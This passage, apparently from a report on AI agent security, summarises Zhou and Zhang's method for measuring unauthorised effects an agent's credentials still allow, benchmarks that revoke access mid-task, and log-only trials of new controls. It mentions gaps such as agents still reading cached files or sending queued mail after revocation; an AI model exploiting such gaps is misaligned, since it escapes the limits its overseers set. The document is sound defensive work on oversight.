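**Permission reviews.** Logs and seeds reveal what agents did, but an agent may hold authority that it hasn't used yet. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should therefore also count the unauthorised effects that remain possible. In the notation of their condition on policies and credentials, these are

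$$X = \alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \setminus [\![P]\!]$$

which is everything the credentials and checks allow, minus everything the approved policy permits. In their mail example, $X$ includes a message to any address other than Alice's, even if the agent has only ever written to her. A test of behaviour alone would pass this agent.

A program can check whether $X$ is empty if the policy and tool descriptions use a sufficiently simple rule language. The descriptions must also err on the side of listing too many effects, and the agent must have no route around the controls. An empty $X$ shows only that the system enforces the policy as written. The data's owners still have to read the policy, check a sample of ownership tags and remove access that no current task needs. Organisations that don't remove access automatically at the end of a session can sensibly start with access left over from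 expired tasks.

Reviews describe permissions at one moment, but many failures occur when permissions change. Zhou and Zhang suggest that benchmarks should define the correct permissions in advance and then alter the workflow under controlled conditions. A company can do this by starting a long task with a test account, withdrawing the account's access to a client's files halfway through, and checking whether the agent can still read cached passages or send a queued email. It is useful to record how long these actions remain possible, because some organisations in Delinea's survey can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end the agent's session.

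Before a new control blocks anything, the company can run it for a few weeks in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. This tests the control on harmless real tasks, which most benchmarks include too few of, and lets the company correct bad rules before they interrupt anyone's work. The new control offers no protection during those weeks, so existing controls have to stay on.
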